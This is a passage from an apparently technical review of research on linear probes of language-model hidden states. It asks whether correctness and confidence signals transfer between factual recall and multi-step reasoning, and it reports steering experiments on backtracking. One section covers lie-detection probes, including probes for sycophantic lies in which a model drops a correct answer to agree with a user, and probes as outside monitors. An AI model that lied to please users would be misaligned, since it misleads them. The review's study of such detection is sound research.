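The second predictor did better on GSM8K than the first, although neither had trained on word problems. One explanation is that a probe or predictor trained on a single task learns that task's quirks, while training on varied tasks makes it learn something more general. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with frozen models in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first fitted a logistic probe to Meta's LLaMA 2 7B using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe classified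 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly, but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other types: short factual questions, summaries, and sentence or story completion. A probe based on the difference of two averages now classified 70% correctly, while asking the model directly whether each text was right gave 65%. In Mistral 7B, another open model, the probe reached 77%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples in each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single flat boundary in hidden-state space with true texts on one side and false texts on the other.

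The result is encouraging, but it provides limited evidence about reasoning errors. None of the eight test datasets contains mathematics or code. The training data also included long-answer versions of two of the test datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers took the wrong answers from the datasets or had OpenAI's models write them, so these were not the model's own mistakes. A signal that identifies false answers from other sources may not identify the model's own errors.

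Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain how a general signal could exist even when probes fail to transfer. They mainly studied Llama 3.3 70B, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four but almost entirely failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on all of them.

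When a probe fails to transfer from one task to another, there may still be a direction that works for both, and the probe may have found a different one. Ying and colleagues found both general and specific directions in the same model. They trained a probe on all types of truth and deception together, deleted its direction from the hidden states, and trained another on what was left. Repeating this gave several mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across many types. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the type. After deleting these directions, they trained probes on one type at a time and found directions that worked well on that type but performed close to chance on the rest.

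Their analysis also shows why the angle between two probes can mislead. Researchers often compare probes by ordinary cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. But hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a difference between two probes has no effect if it lies where the data barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how the hidden states vary:

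cos_Σ(a, b) = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))

Nearly perpendicular probes are weak evidence for separate signals. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and only the first ever changes. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) would rank every example identically. Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, which is nearly opposite, but their weighted cosine, which ignores the number that never changes, is 1. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

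A probe trained jointly on two tasks can work on both even when the model has no signal that the tasks share. Suppose that the first number in the hidden state is 1 when the model recalls a fact correctly and 0 when it does not, and that the second number does the same for arithmetic. Each number stays at 0 on the other task. A probe trained on both tasks can learn the weights (1, 1) and separate right from wrong answers perfectly on both. But a probe trained only on facts has the weights (1, 0) and gives every arithmetic problem the same score, so its AUROC on arithmetic is 0.5.

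Ying and colleagues' steering results led them to raise the possibility that the general direction is a sum of specific ones that is useful to an outside monitor but plays no part in how the model works. They steered a smaller Llama model on factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Most of the specific directions strengthened this preference, by 0.05 on average in log-probability, while the general direction weakened it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction had also absorbed information about sycophancy, which could have interfered with factual recall, but the possibility remains. The experiment doesn't link the general direction to the known-entity or "can't answer" features from the factual circuit.

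Detecting lies is also different from detecting mistakes. When a model lies to please a user, its hidden states may still represent the true answer, and a probe can detect the mismatch. But when it writes 7 × 8 = 54 by mistake, it may represent that statement as true, in which case even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong. The logical statements in the study don't show whether a probe can catch such mistakes, because the model only reads each statement and doesn't work through a long derivation where it could make one.

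### From trivia to MATH-500

Xi and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a logistic probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states for 10,000 TriviaQA questions, taken after the model's chain of thought and just before its answer. They then applied the frozen probe to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each. The probe's training data contained no mathematics, and they did not adjust its probabilities afterwards.

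| Signal on MATH-500 | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.638 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Frozen TriviaQA probe | 0.864 | 0.398 | 0.236 |
| Stated confidence after fine-tuning on trivia, original scores | 0.718 | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| Stated confidence after fine-tuning on trivia, probe's scores | 0.872 | 0.053 | 0.077 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.864 on mathematics is the best single piece of evidence for a common signal. It is higher than the probe's AUROC on two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (0.826) and SimpleQA (0.705). The frozen probe's ability to rank answers transfers from facts to mathematics, which is hard to explain if the two kinds of correctness have nothing in common in the hidden states.

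The probe's probabilities were far too low on average on MATH-500. Its calibration error was at most 0.078 on three other factual datasets, but 0.398 on MATH-500. The model got 94.4% of the scored MATH-500 attempts right, compared with about 73% on TriviaQA. With so few wrong answers, overconfidence can account for at most 0.056 of the calibration error, so most of it must be underconfidence. The probe's average probability for these attempts was therefore between 0.55 and 0.66. An agent that acted only when the probe's probability was above 0.95 would have held back on many problems it had solved correctly.

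The stated confidence looks much better calibrated, but mostly because the model was nearly always right. Always predicting 0.944 would have given a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.053, about the same as the stated confidence.

The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to train the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. Xi and colleagues sampled the model's reasoning on trivia, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. They trained a second model the same way but kept the original stated confidences. Both were fine-tuned only on trivia, but on mathematics the first model's stated confidence ranked its answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.718. Learning to report a factual signal therefore improved the model's stated confidence on mathematics. As with P(IK), though,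 fine-tuning changed the model and may have strengthened a previously weaker link between the tasks.

The researchers computed the 0.864 from only 70% of the attempts, because in most of the others the model wrote its confidence in a format that their software did not read. Of the roughly 3,500 attempts they scored, about 200 were wrong. If most of these errors come from a few hard problems, as seems likely, the result depends on those few problems. The 0.864 is also a pooled AUROC, so it could come largely from telling hard problems from easy ones. On factual questions, the probe's within-problem AUROC was only 0.650 across four datasets, and it may be similarly weak on mathematics.

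By the end of a chain of thought, the hidden state may reflect how long the model has worked and how often it has hesitated, which are signs of trouble in both trivia and mathematics. On TriviaQA, a classifier given only such surface features, token probabilities and the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe. There is no matching comparison for MATH-500. A shared signal that only tracked how long the model took would be useful, but it would have little to do with the features involved in recognising names.

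Other recent work suggests that arithmetic shares less with other kinds of reasoning than those kinds share with one another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks to separate what it calls recovering and failed hidden states. In two small open models, probes trained on one task and tested on another scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairings. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROCs were between 0.62 and 0.75 for transfer among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, but only 0.55 to 0.60 for transfer from arithmetic to these tasks. The comparison did not include transfer from factual recall, so it supports a partly shared signal only within reasoning.

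### Steering confidence during reasoning

If a model has a general confidence signal, changing it should change how the model works. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reasoning model stops when it reaches an answer or backtracks, often with a word such as "Wait", and goes over the problem again. They used Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. About 87% of the chains of thought contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer about eight times on average.

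To find a confidence direction, the team interrupted the model after each proposed answer and added the unfinished sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They then split the proposals at the median into high and low confidence, and took the difference between the average hidden states of 100 proposals from each group.

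They repeated the procedure on five datasets. Three contain mathematics problems, and two (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro) contain multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. Within each model, the five directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Words associated with the direction in Olmo included "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other.

Adding or subtracting the direction changed the model's stated confidence, as expected. It also changed how likely the model was to backtrack, although the researchers had not used backtracking to define the direction. When they added the direction at the end of a proposed answer, the probability that the next word would begin a backtrack fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. The directions that worked best for this all came from mathematics datasets, but they also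 worked on the multiple-choice questions.

Cheng and colleagues then steered the model from a proposal in the middle of its chain of thought through the rest of its reasoning. Steering towards higher confidence removed about 1,300 tokens and four further proposals on average, while steering towards lower confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case. When they steered gently towards confidence from the first token of the response, responses became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell further on some hard problems. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, though with only 30 problems this is a difference of a few attempts. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy, but responses shortened by only about half as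 much.

This is causal evidence that, across several subjects, one direction influences both the confidence a model states and whether it checks its work. No result from trivia probes shows this much.

### Confidence or readiness to commit?

However, the direction may not track correctness. Cheng and colleagues fitted it to the confidence that models state. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The direction could therefore encode a tendency to express confidence and move on. It would then have the observed effects on backtracking and length even if it were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

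The small effect on accuracy is consistent with this reading but does not establish it. Most chains of thought contained only one answer, so extra checking usually led back to the same answer. Steering therefore had few chances to change whether an answer was right, even if the direction does carry information about correctness.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects more than tone. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the internal representations behind it contain information that token probabilities do not. A direction fitted on stated confidence might therefore capture a real assessment of the answer as well as a readiness to commit to it. Cheng and colleagues also found a second direction, which separates final proposals from earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did but affected stated confidence much less,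 so the confidence direction does more than control when the chain of thought ends.

Some of the similarity behind the cosine of 0.85 could come from the shared setting, because the researchers read every hidden state at the end of the same sentence about confidence, just before the model was due to write a digit. They also tested other wordings, including a scale from 1 to 100 and a choice between "low", "medium" and "high", and the resulting directions had similar effects. But the researchers asked for confidence in every prompt, so the results can't show whether the directions reflect an assessment of the answer or a habit of sounding certain.

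The five datasets also lack a pure test of recall. Some MMLU-Pro questions depend heavily on knowledge, but the model sees the possible answers and reasons about them before it states its confidence. A direction shared by these datasets may therefore be specific to reasoning about a proposed answer. It is unknown whether the direction also separates a birthday the model remembers from one it invents. Cheng and colleagues caution that steering may push the direction further than models do in ordinary use. Che and Li found the same problem with the features for unfamiliar names.

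Comparing many models gives another reason to separate a model's general readiness to say it can solve problems from its assessment of a particular problem. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from several companies whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks. Models that said yes more readily on one set of questions tended to do so on others. Between a factual benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, the median correlation in this readiness was about 0.5 across five sets of answers. The models' answers largely agreed on which factual questions would be hard and differed mainly in how confident a model had to be before saying yes, but their answers about mathematics showed no such common scale of difficulty.

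A model's general level of confidence thus accounted for part of what carried over between subjects, and it does not help identify the model's errors. But these findings describe differences between models, and they concern stated confidence rather than hidden states. Models trained for reasoning also tended to attempt the mathematics problems when asked if they could solve them, so their replies reflected work already done. The findings are compatible with an internal signal that is shared across subjects but that the models fail to report.

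An adapted version of the backtracking experiment could decide between the two readings. Researchers could fit a correctness direction on trivia that a model answers from memory, freeze it, and apply it to the 11% to 16% of chains of thought in which the model proposes more than one answer. If the direction measures correctness in general, right proposals should score higher on it than wrong ones within the same chain of thought. Steering along it at ordinary strengths should also make the model more or less likely to recheck its proposals.

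## The view that facts and reasoning have separate signals

Recalling a capital city and working out a discount are different processes, and a model may have a separate uncertainty signal for each. If so, a correctness direction learned from trivia should predict mistakes on other factual questions but not in reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

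For each model, they computed this direction from hidden states at the end of TriviaQA questions, and chose the layer using 10,000 questions that they then set aside. They applied the direction unchanged to five other datasets. Three contain factual questions: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The fourth contains one-step calculations such as 5 plus 2 or 531 times 955. The fifth, GSM8K, contains word problems that take several steps. The table gives the AUROC of each model's trivia direction.

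| Model | Trivia | People | Cities | Medals | One-step arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
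| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The directions worked well on questions about cities and almost equally well on one-step arithmetic. On GSM8K, they ranked answers only slightly better than chance in most models. They did no better than chance in the largest Llama model, even though its direction did best on trivia.

The trivia direction performed near chance on GSM8K at every sample size tested. On the other datasets, a direction based on 160 trivia questions already worked well, and one based on 2,560 did as well as one based on all 48,540. The failure on GSM8K therefore does not come from a noisy estimate of the direction.

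When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a direction from GSM8K itself, it correctly predicted success or failure on 65% to 67% of new problems, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. (These percentages seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight. Otherwise, predicting failure every time would have scored between 56% and 89%, depending on the model.) The hidden states therefore held some information about success on GSM8K's word problems that the trivia direction missed. The directions for the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular. The main exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which were also closer to the trivia direction.

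### Word problems without written steps

Each GSM8K prompt began with three example problems that gave the final answer straight after the question, with no working. The researchers used the same prompt for the DeepSeek model, which had been through reasoning training. The six models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems, although several of them can solve most of GSM8K when they write out their steps. The experiment therefore tests whether a trivia direction can predict success at multi-step problems that a model answers at once, not whether it can detect an error in a chain of thought.

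This may explain much of the conflict with Xi and colleagues. Their trivia probe transferred well to MATH-500, but it read the hidden state after a full chain of thought. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia predictor used only the question, and it was also weak on GSM8K.

The choice of layer also made the failure look more complete than it was. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the layer that worked best on trivia, which in Llama 3.3 70B was layer 76 of 80. In that model, the trivia direction's AUROC on GSM8K is 0.499 at layer 76 but 0.625 at layer 32. Across the six models, the AUROC at the best layer for GSM8K is between 0.55 and 0.68. These figures are somewhat inflated because each layer was chosen by its score on GSM8K. In Ministral the best layer was layer 2, which is probably too early for the model to have assessed the problem, so the direction may have responded to something simple,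 such as the problem's wording or length.

The successful transfer to one-step arithmetic fits poorly with the researchers' own conclusion that factual and arithmetical correctness may lie along different directions. Perhaps the model has memorised the answer to 5 plus 2 as it would any other fact, while a product of two three-digit numbers is like an obscure name, rare in training text and likely to produce an error. The transfer would then depend on recall in both cases.

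The trivia direction seems to track something close to familiarity. In Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" scored even lower than questions they tried and got wrong. A typical GSM8K problem contains nothing obscure. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. If internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues, such a problem contains little for a trivia direction to detect.

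Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained predictors that used only a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The trivia directions usually transferred better than these text predictors, but on GSM8K the text predictors did better for four of the six models. The researchers take the directions' general advantage as evidence that they reflect the model's own competence, although Ashuach and colleagues question how much of such a signal is privileged knowledge.

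### The same facts with more steps

Moving from trivia to word problems changes the subject, question length and amount of computation all at once. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) kept the subject fixed and added steps. Its probes predict whether a statement the model reads is true, rather than whether the model's own answer is right.

The simplest statements place one city in one country. Others negate such a claim or join two of them with "and". More complex statements involve counting, such as the claim that exactly two cities on a list are in Italy. The list has two cities in the easiest version and five in a harder one. The hardest version has claims about two countries and a list of six cities. A parallel series uses equations with one, two or three operations, and the false results are off by at most 10.

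All the factual statements depend on knowing which country a city is in. A model that can place each city in its country separately has all the facts it needs to check the count. The longer lists therefore add computation without requiring a new kind of fact.

The main results come from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on the two-city lists separated true from false statements of that kind almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the five-city lists was 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82 on them. The hidden states therefore contained information about the truth of the longer statements, but the two-city probe's direction captured little of it.

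Both kinds of list use the same wording, which makes this comparison cleaner than the one between trivia and GSM8K. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country without counting, and Poulis and colleagues think it takes this shortcut. They also trained a separate probe for each list length. AUROC fell from almost 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with five, mostly at the third city, when the shortcut stops working.

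The equations gave a similar result. A probe trained on single operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, worked well on other single operations, much worse on two, and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on three. The single-operation probe separated true from false statements about one or two cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, so in this model it transferred better from arithmetic to geography than from one operation to two.

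The important distinction may therefore be between claims a model can check almost immediately and claims that require it to keep track of intermediate results. Facts and simple arithmetic would both be in the first group. This would fit the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose directions found using trivia questions worked on one-step arithmetic but not on word problems.

### Where in the model each signal appears

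The signals also appear at different depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, while a probe for single arithmetic operations still scored about 0.65 at layer 12. The signals for longer counts also appeared late. A comparison at one layer can therefore test the model after it has assessed a fact but before it has finished a calculation.

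An early signal can mislead even when it scores perfectly on its own task. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe for simple facts ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This would happen if the probe detected only whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris is in France" would then score high, while "Paris is not in Australia" would score low although it is also true. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

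The prompt also affects transfer. When Poulis and colleagues asked "Is the following correct?" before each statement, transfer from arithmetic improved, even though the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Across three prompts that asked for an assessment, the single-operation probe was essentially perfect on the simple factual statements, and the two-operation probe averaged 0.96. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, the benefit appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were applied to simple facts.

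Asking a model to judge a statement may thus bring partly separate signals together. That would fit the suggestion from the factual circuit that different detectors feed a common decision to answer or decline. But asking did not fix transfer to the harder tasks, since probes trained on other tasks still did poorly on the longer counts with every prompt tested.

Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length, since harder statements are also longer. Their four models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none had been trained for extended reasoning. The models also had to do all the counting or arithmetic while reading the statement, without writing down intermediate results. Under one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on such equations. The model may not have worked out the answer, in which case its hidden states would contain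 no correct judgement for a probe to find.

A chain of thought breaks a long calculation into short claims, so a direction that works for single operations might detect an error in one written line even though it fails on the whole calculation. Poulis and colleagues did not test this.

### Directions that differ even among facts

The idea of separate signals predates these experiments. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on hidden states at the exact tokens that contain the answer. The classifiers detected errors better than earlier methods, but they generalised only to tasks that require similar skills. The researchers took this as evidence against a universal truthfulness feature.

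However, probes can fail to transfer even between factual datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with right or wrong answers already attached, and trained probes on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. They then tested the probes in eight models on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across the models.

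Cho and colleagues fitted new probes to each of these datasets and got AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.96. They concluded that a correctness signal is present but lies along a different direction. Training on several datasets together restored transfer, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.91 in the chat models, which fits the earlier results on jointly trained directions.

The most extreme case was HaluEval, a dataset whose examples each combine a question, a passage and an answer. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, which is worse than guessing, while probes fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

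Reversing the probe's ranking would turn the score of 0.18 into 0.82, whereas a score of 0.5 would stay the same. So in at least one model, the TruthfulQA direction carried considerable information about HaluEval answers despite the low cosine similarity, but with the wrong sign.

An invented example shows how the format of a dataset can cause such a reversal. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones in every dataset, and the second number tracks how cautious the answer sounds. In one dataset, the right answers sound more cautious, so they average (1, 2) while the wrong ones average (0, 0). The difference-of-averages probe then has the weights (1, 2). In another dataset, right answers average (1, 0) and wrong ones (0, 1). The probe gives the right answers an average score of 1 and the wrong ones an average score of 2, so it ranks them backwards,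 although the first number alone separates them perfectly in both datasets.

The format could also explain part of the result on GSM8K. The one-step calculations in that experiment are short questions with short answers, much like trivia, while a GSM8K problem is a small story whose answer the model must put in a box. The trivia direction may have failed partly because the text looked different, not only because the problems required more reasoning. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing short multi-step calculations in the style of trivia questions, or by turning trivia questions into stories.

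However, the trivia directions transferred to several factual datasets in the same experiment, so their failure on GSM8K is more notable than a similar failure would be in Cho and colleagues' results. The difference may come from the training data. TriviaQA covers many subjects, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA may depend heavily on what distinguishes a misconception from its correction.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found the same general pattern. Probes for different tasks usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The clearest exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, which had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Hidden states for mathematics clustered well apart from those for the factual tasks, and the distance between tasks was much more prominent than the difference between right and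 wrong answers.

Such clusters do not establish that the correctness signals differ. Hidden states also represent what a text is about, so mathematics problems would cluster separately from trivia even if one direction separated right from wrong answers in both. The cosines are more relevant, but they explained only 35% of the variation in how much a probe's performance dropped on another task. Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine would be a better test of whether the directions differ.

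### Confidence across facts, logic and mathematics

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested transfer between broader subjects, using five open models and three datasets each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Kale trained some probes directly on whether answers were right, and others in two stages. The first stage trained a probe on hidden states from after the answer, and the second trained a predictor to reproduce that probe's probabilities from hidden states before the answer. The aim was to get some of the accuracy of a late signal without having to generate the answer first.

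Within a subject, both the ordinary probes and the two-stage predictors transferred to new datasets to some extent. With 25 training examples, their average calibration errors on a new dataset were about 0.41 and 0.40, respectively. With 500 examples, the errors fell to about 0.31 and 0.27.

More data did not help between subjects. The ordinary probes had an error of 0.567 with 25 examples and 0.601 with 500. The two-stage predictors had an error of 0.603 with 25 examples and 0.561 with 500, with no steady trend in between. Kale concludes that the signals do not appear to form a universal representation of confidence.

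These errors are so large that the transferred probes gave worse probabilities than a constant guess of 0.5 would have. Kale selected the data so that between 35% and 65% of answers were right, which means the constant guess would have had a calibration error of at most 0.15. An error near 0.6 requires probabilities close to 0 or 1 that are badly wrong on average, such as near-certainty on a dataset where only 40% of answers are right.

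But Kale reports only calibration error for this test. The probes may still have ranked right answers above wrong ones, as the frozen trivia probe did on MATH-500 despite its poor calibration. Kale's result is strong evidence that calibration doesn't carry over between subjects, but it leaves open whether ranking does.

Mathematical success was also hard to predict without transfer. When Kale trained and tested probes on mathematics, their average AUROC was 0.634 before the answer and 0.668 after it, compared with 0.696 and 0.756 for facts. Weak performance on mathematics is therefore partly a sign that these models' hidden states contain less accessible information about success there. To measure what is lost in transfer, researchers need to compare a transferred probe with one trained on the new task.

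Evidence from models' written output also points towards separate signals. Moran and Whiting trained a classifier on features of the reasoning that models write while judging whether they can solve a question. It transferred between two mathematics benchmarks with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but did no better than chance between mathematics and factual recall. Its AUROCs were modest even on the benchmarks it was trained on, between 0.62 and 0.77, and Moran and Whiting think the transfer within mathematics relied on surface cues. The failure to transfer between mathematics and factual recall may only reflect differences in the words models use to discuss calculations and facts.

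### What failed transfer can establish

The probes in an early study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), detected when a model's text departed from source material in the prompt, but they did not generalise across tasks. This failure is ambiguous, because the probes may have learned the quirks of each dataset or there may have been no common signal to find.

Testing transfer in both directions can help distinguish these explanations. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model's check of its own answer would turn out. It used TriviaQA and MNLI, a dataset in which the model judges how two sentences are logically related. The probe trained on TriviaQA was close to chance on MNLI, with an AUROC of 0.587, while the probe trained on MNLI reached 0.868. But the MNLI probe reached 0.934 on TriviaQA, not far below the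 TriviaQA probe's 0.986.

So a direction that works on both tasks exists, even though the probe trained on trivia did not learn it. Trivia may offer several ways to predict the outcome, most of them specific to recall, while MNLI offers fewer such task-specific ways. The study also tested whether probes could predict which wrong answers the model could correct. The directions these probes learned on the two tasks were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.069, but the probes transferred partially, with AUROCs of 0.627 from trivia to MNLI and 0.719 from MNLI to trivia.

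The same could be true of facts and multi-step reasoning. A direction learned from trivia can rely on how famous a name is, which doesn't help with word problems. If the direction were learned from many kinds of word problem instead, it would have to rely on something else, which might also work on trivia. This is plausible because Poulis and colleagues' probes for arithmetic transferred well to statements about cities.

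## The view that probes of reasoning read problem difficulty

A probe might predict a model's success in mathematics from the difficulty of the problem. On this view, the hidden states encode what kind of problem it is, and the probe learns which kinds the model tends to get wrong. The model need not have any internal sign that it is about to fail or has just made a mistake. A teacher can similarly guess which problems a student will get wrong without access to the student's thoughts, because an olympiad problem is plainly harder than calculating change in a shop.

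This view combines two claims that need separate tests. If difficulty is public, another model's hidden states should predict a model's failures about as well as its own do. If a probe detects something about the problem rather than the attempt, it should give similar scores to successful and failed attempts at the same problem. A signal could pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model's hidden states might show that it is unusually weak at geometry, which would be privileged knowledge, without showing which of its attempts at a geometry problem had gone wrong.

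### Predicting one model's errors from another's hidden states

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen may have known more and spotted Llama's wrong answers, but even with the answers hidden, the paper found little sign that a model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness.

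Ashuach and colleagues made a similar comparison with probes, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They took factual questions from TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA, competition problems from MATH, and grade-school word problems from GSM1K, a newer counterpart of GSM8K. For each target model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's own hidden states, and other probes used the hidden states of the other models as they processed the same question. The models wrote out their reasoning on the mathematics problems, but the probes used only hidden states at the last token of the question.

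The self-probe mostly did not do best on the full test sets, though it should have if the models had privileged knowledge. In mathematics, the hidden states of other models and of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, predicted the target model's success as well as its own did. On facts, the self-probe clearly beat the other models' probes for only one of the three models.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison hid a real difference, because the models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain a private signal of whether it has stored a fact. Llama has usually stored the same facts, so this signal also predicts Llama's success. A probe on Gemma's states can then predict Llama's success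 as well as a probe on Llama's own states, even if each model has privileged knowledge.

The team therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so Gemma's private signal now makes predictions of Llama's success worse instead of better. This effect can exaggerate a self-probe's advantage, but it can occur only if Gemma's hidden states contain information about Gemma's own success.

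The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. It comes from a version of the test that also included a larger model, Qwen 3 32B.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
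| Qwen 3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The advantages on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are all statistically significant. On Mintaka, only Llama's advantage is significant, although all three smaller models had a significant advantage there before the team added the larger model. No self-probe had an advantage on MATH.

Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%. This figure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

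share closed = (self − best other) / (1 − best other)

On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe beat the best other probe by 0.034, which closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. The best other probe must therefore have scored about 0.50, and the self-probe about 0.53. At the best layer, Gemma's advantage was larger, at 0.081. So the models seem to have privileged knowledge about facts, but a probe that uses only the question can extract little of it when models disagree.

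On GSM1K, the three smaller models' self-probes did worse than the best other probes by 0.090 to 0.145, even at the best layer. These figures are rough because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. The result on MATH is firmer, since each pair disagreed on more than 2,500 problems.

The factual advantage was near zero in the earliest layers, became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, and then grew. This fits the earlier account of factual recall, in which a model first assembles a name and then retrieves facts about it. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero at every layer, so averaging over layers had not hidden a private signal in a few of them.

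To see what the self-probes relied on, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns. They then gave the model only the words "This text discusses" followed by that list, and a new probe predicted whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On the three factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. On MATH they kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic, and some topics are harder than others. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to about 0.49, since words such as "savings account" don't indicate how many steps a problem needs.

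These results may reconcile the difficulty view with the view that facts and reasoning have separate signals. Whether a model remembers a fact depends partly on chance details of its own training, which another model can't observe. But any model that can understand a problem can detect how many steps it needs. The part of a trivia signal that reflects the model's own training may therefore have no counterpart in mathematics, and only the part that other models could also detect, such as how unusual the question seems, would transfer.

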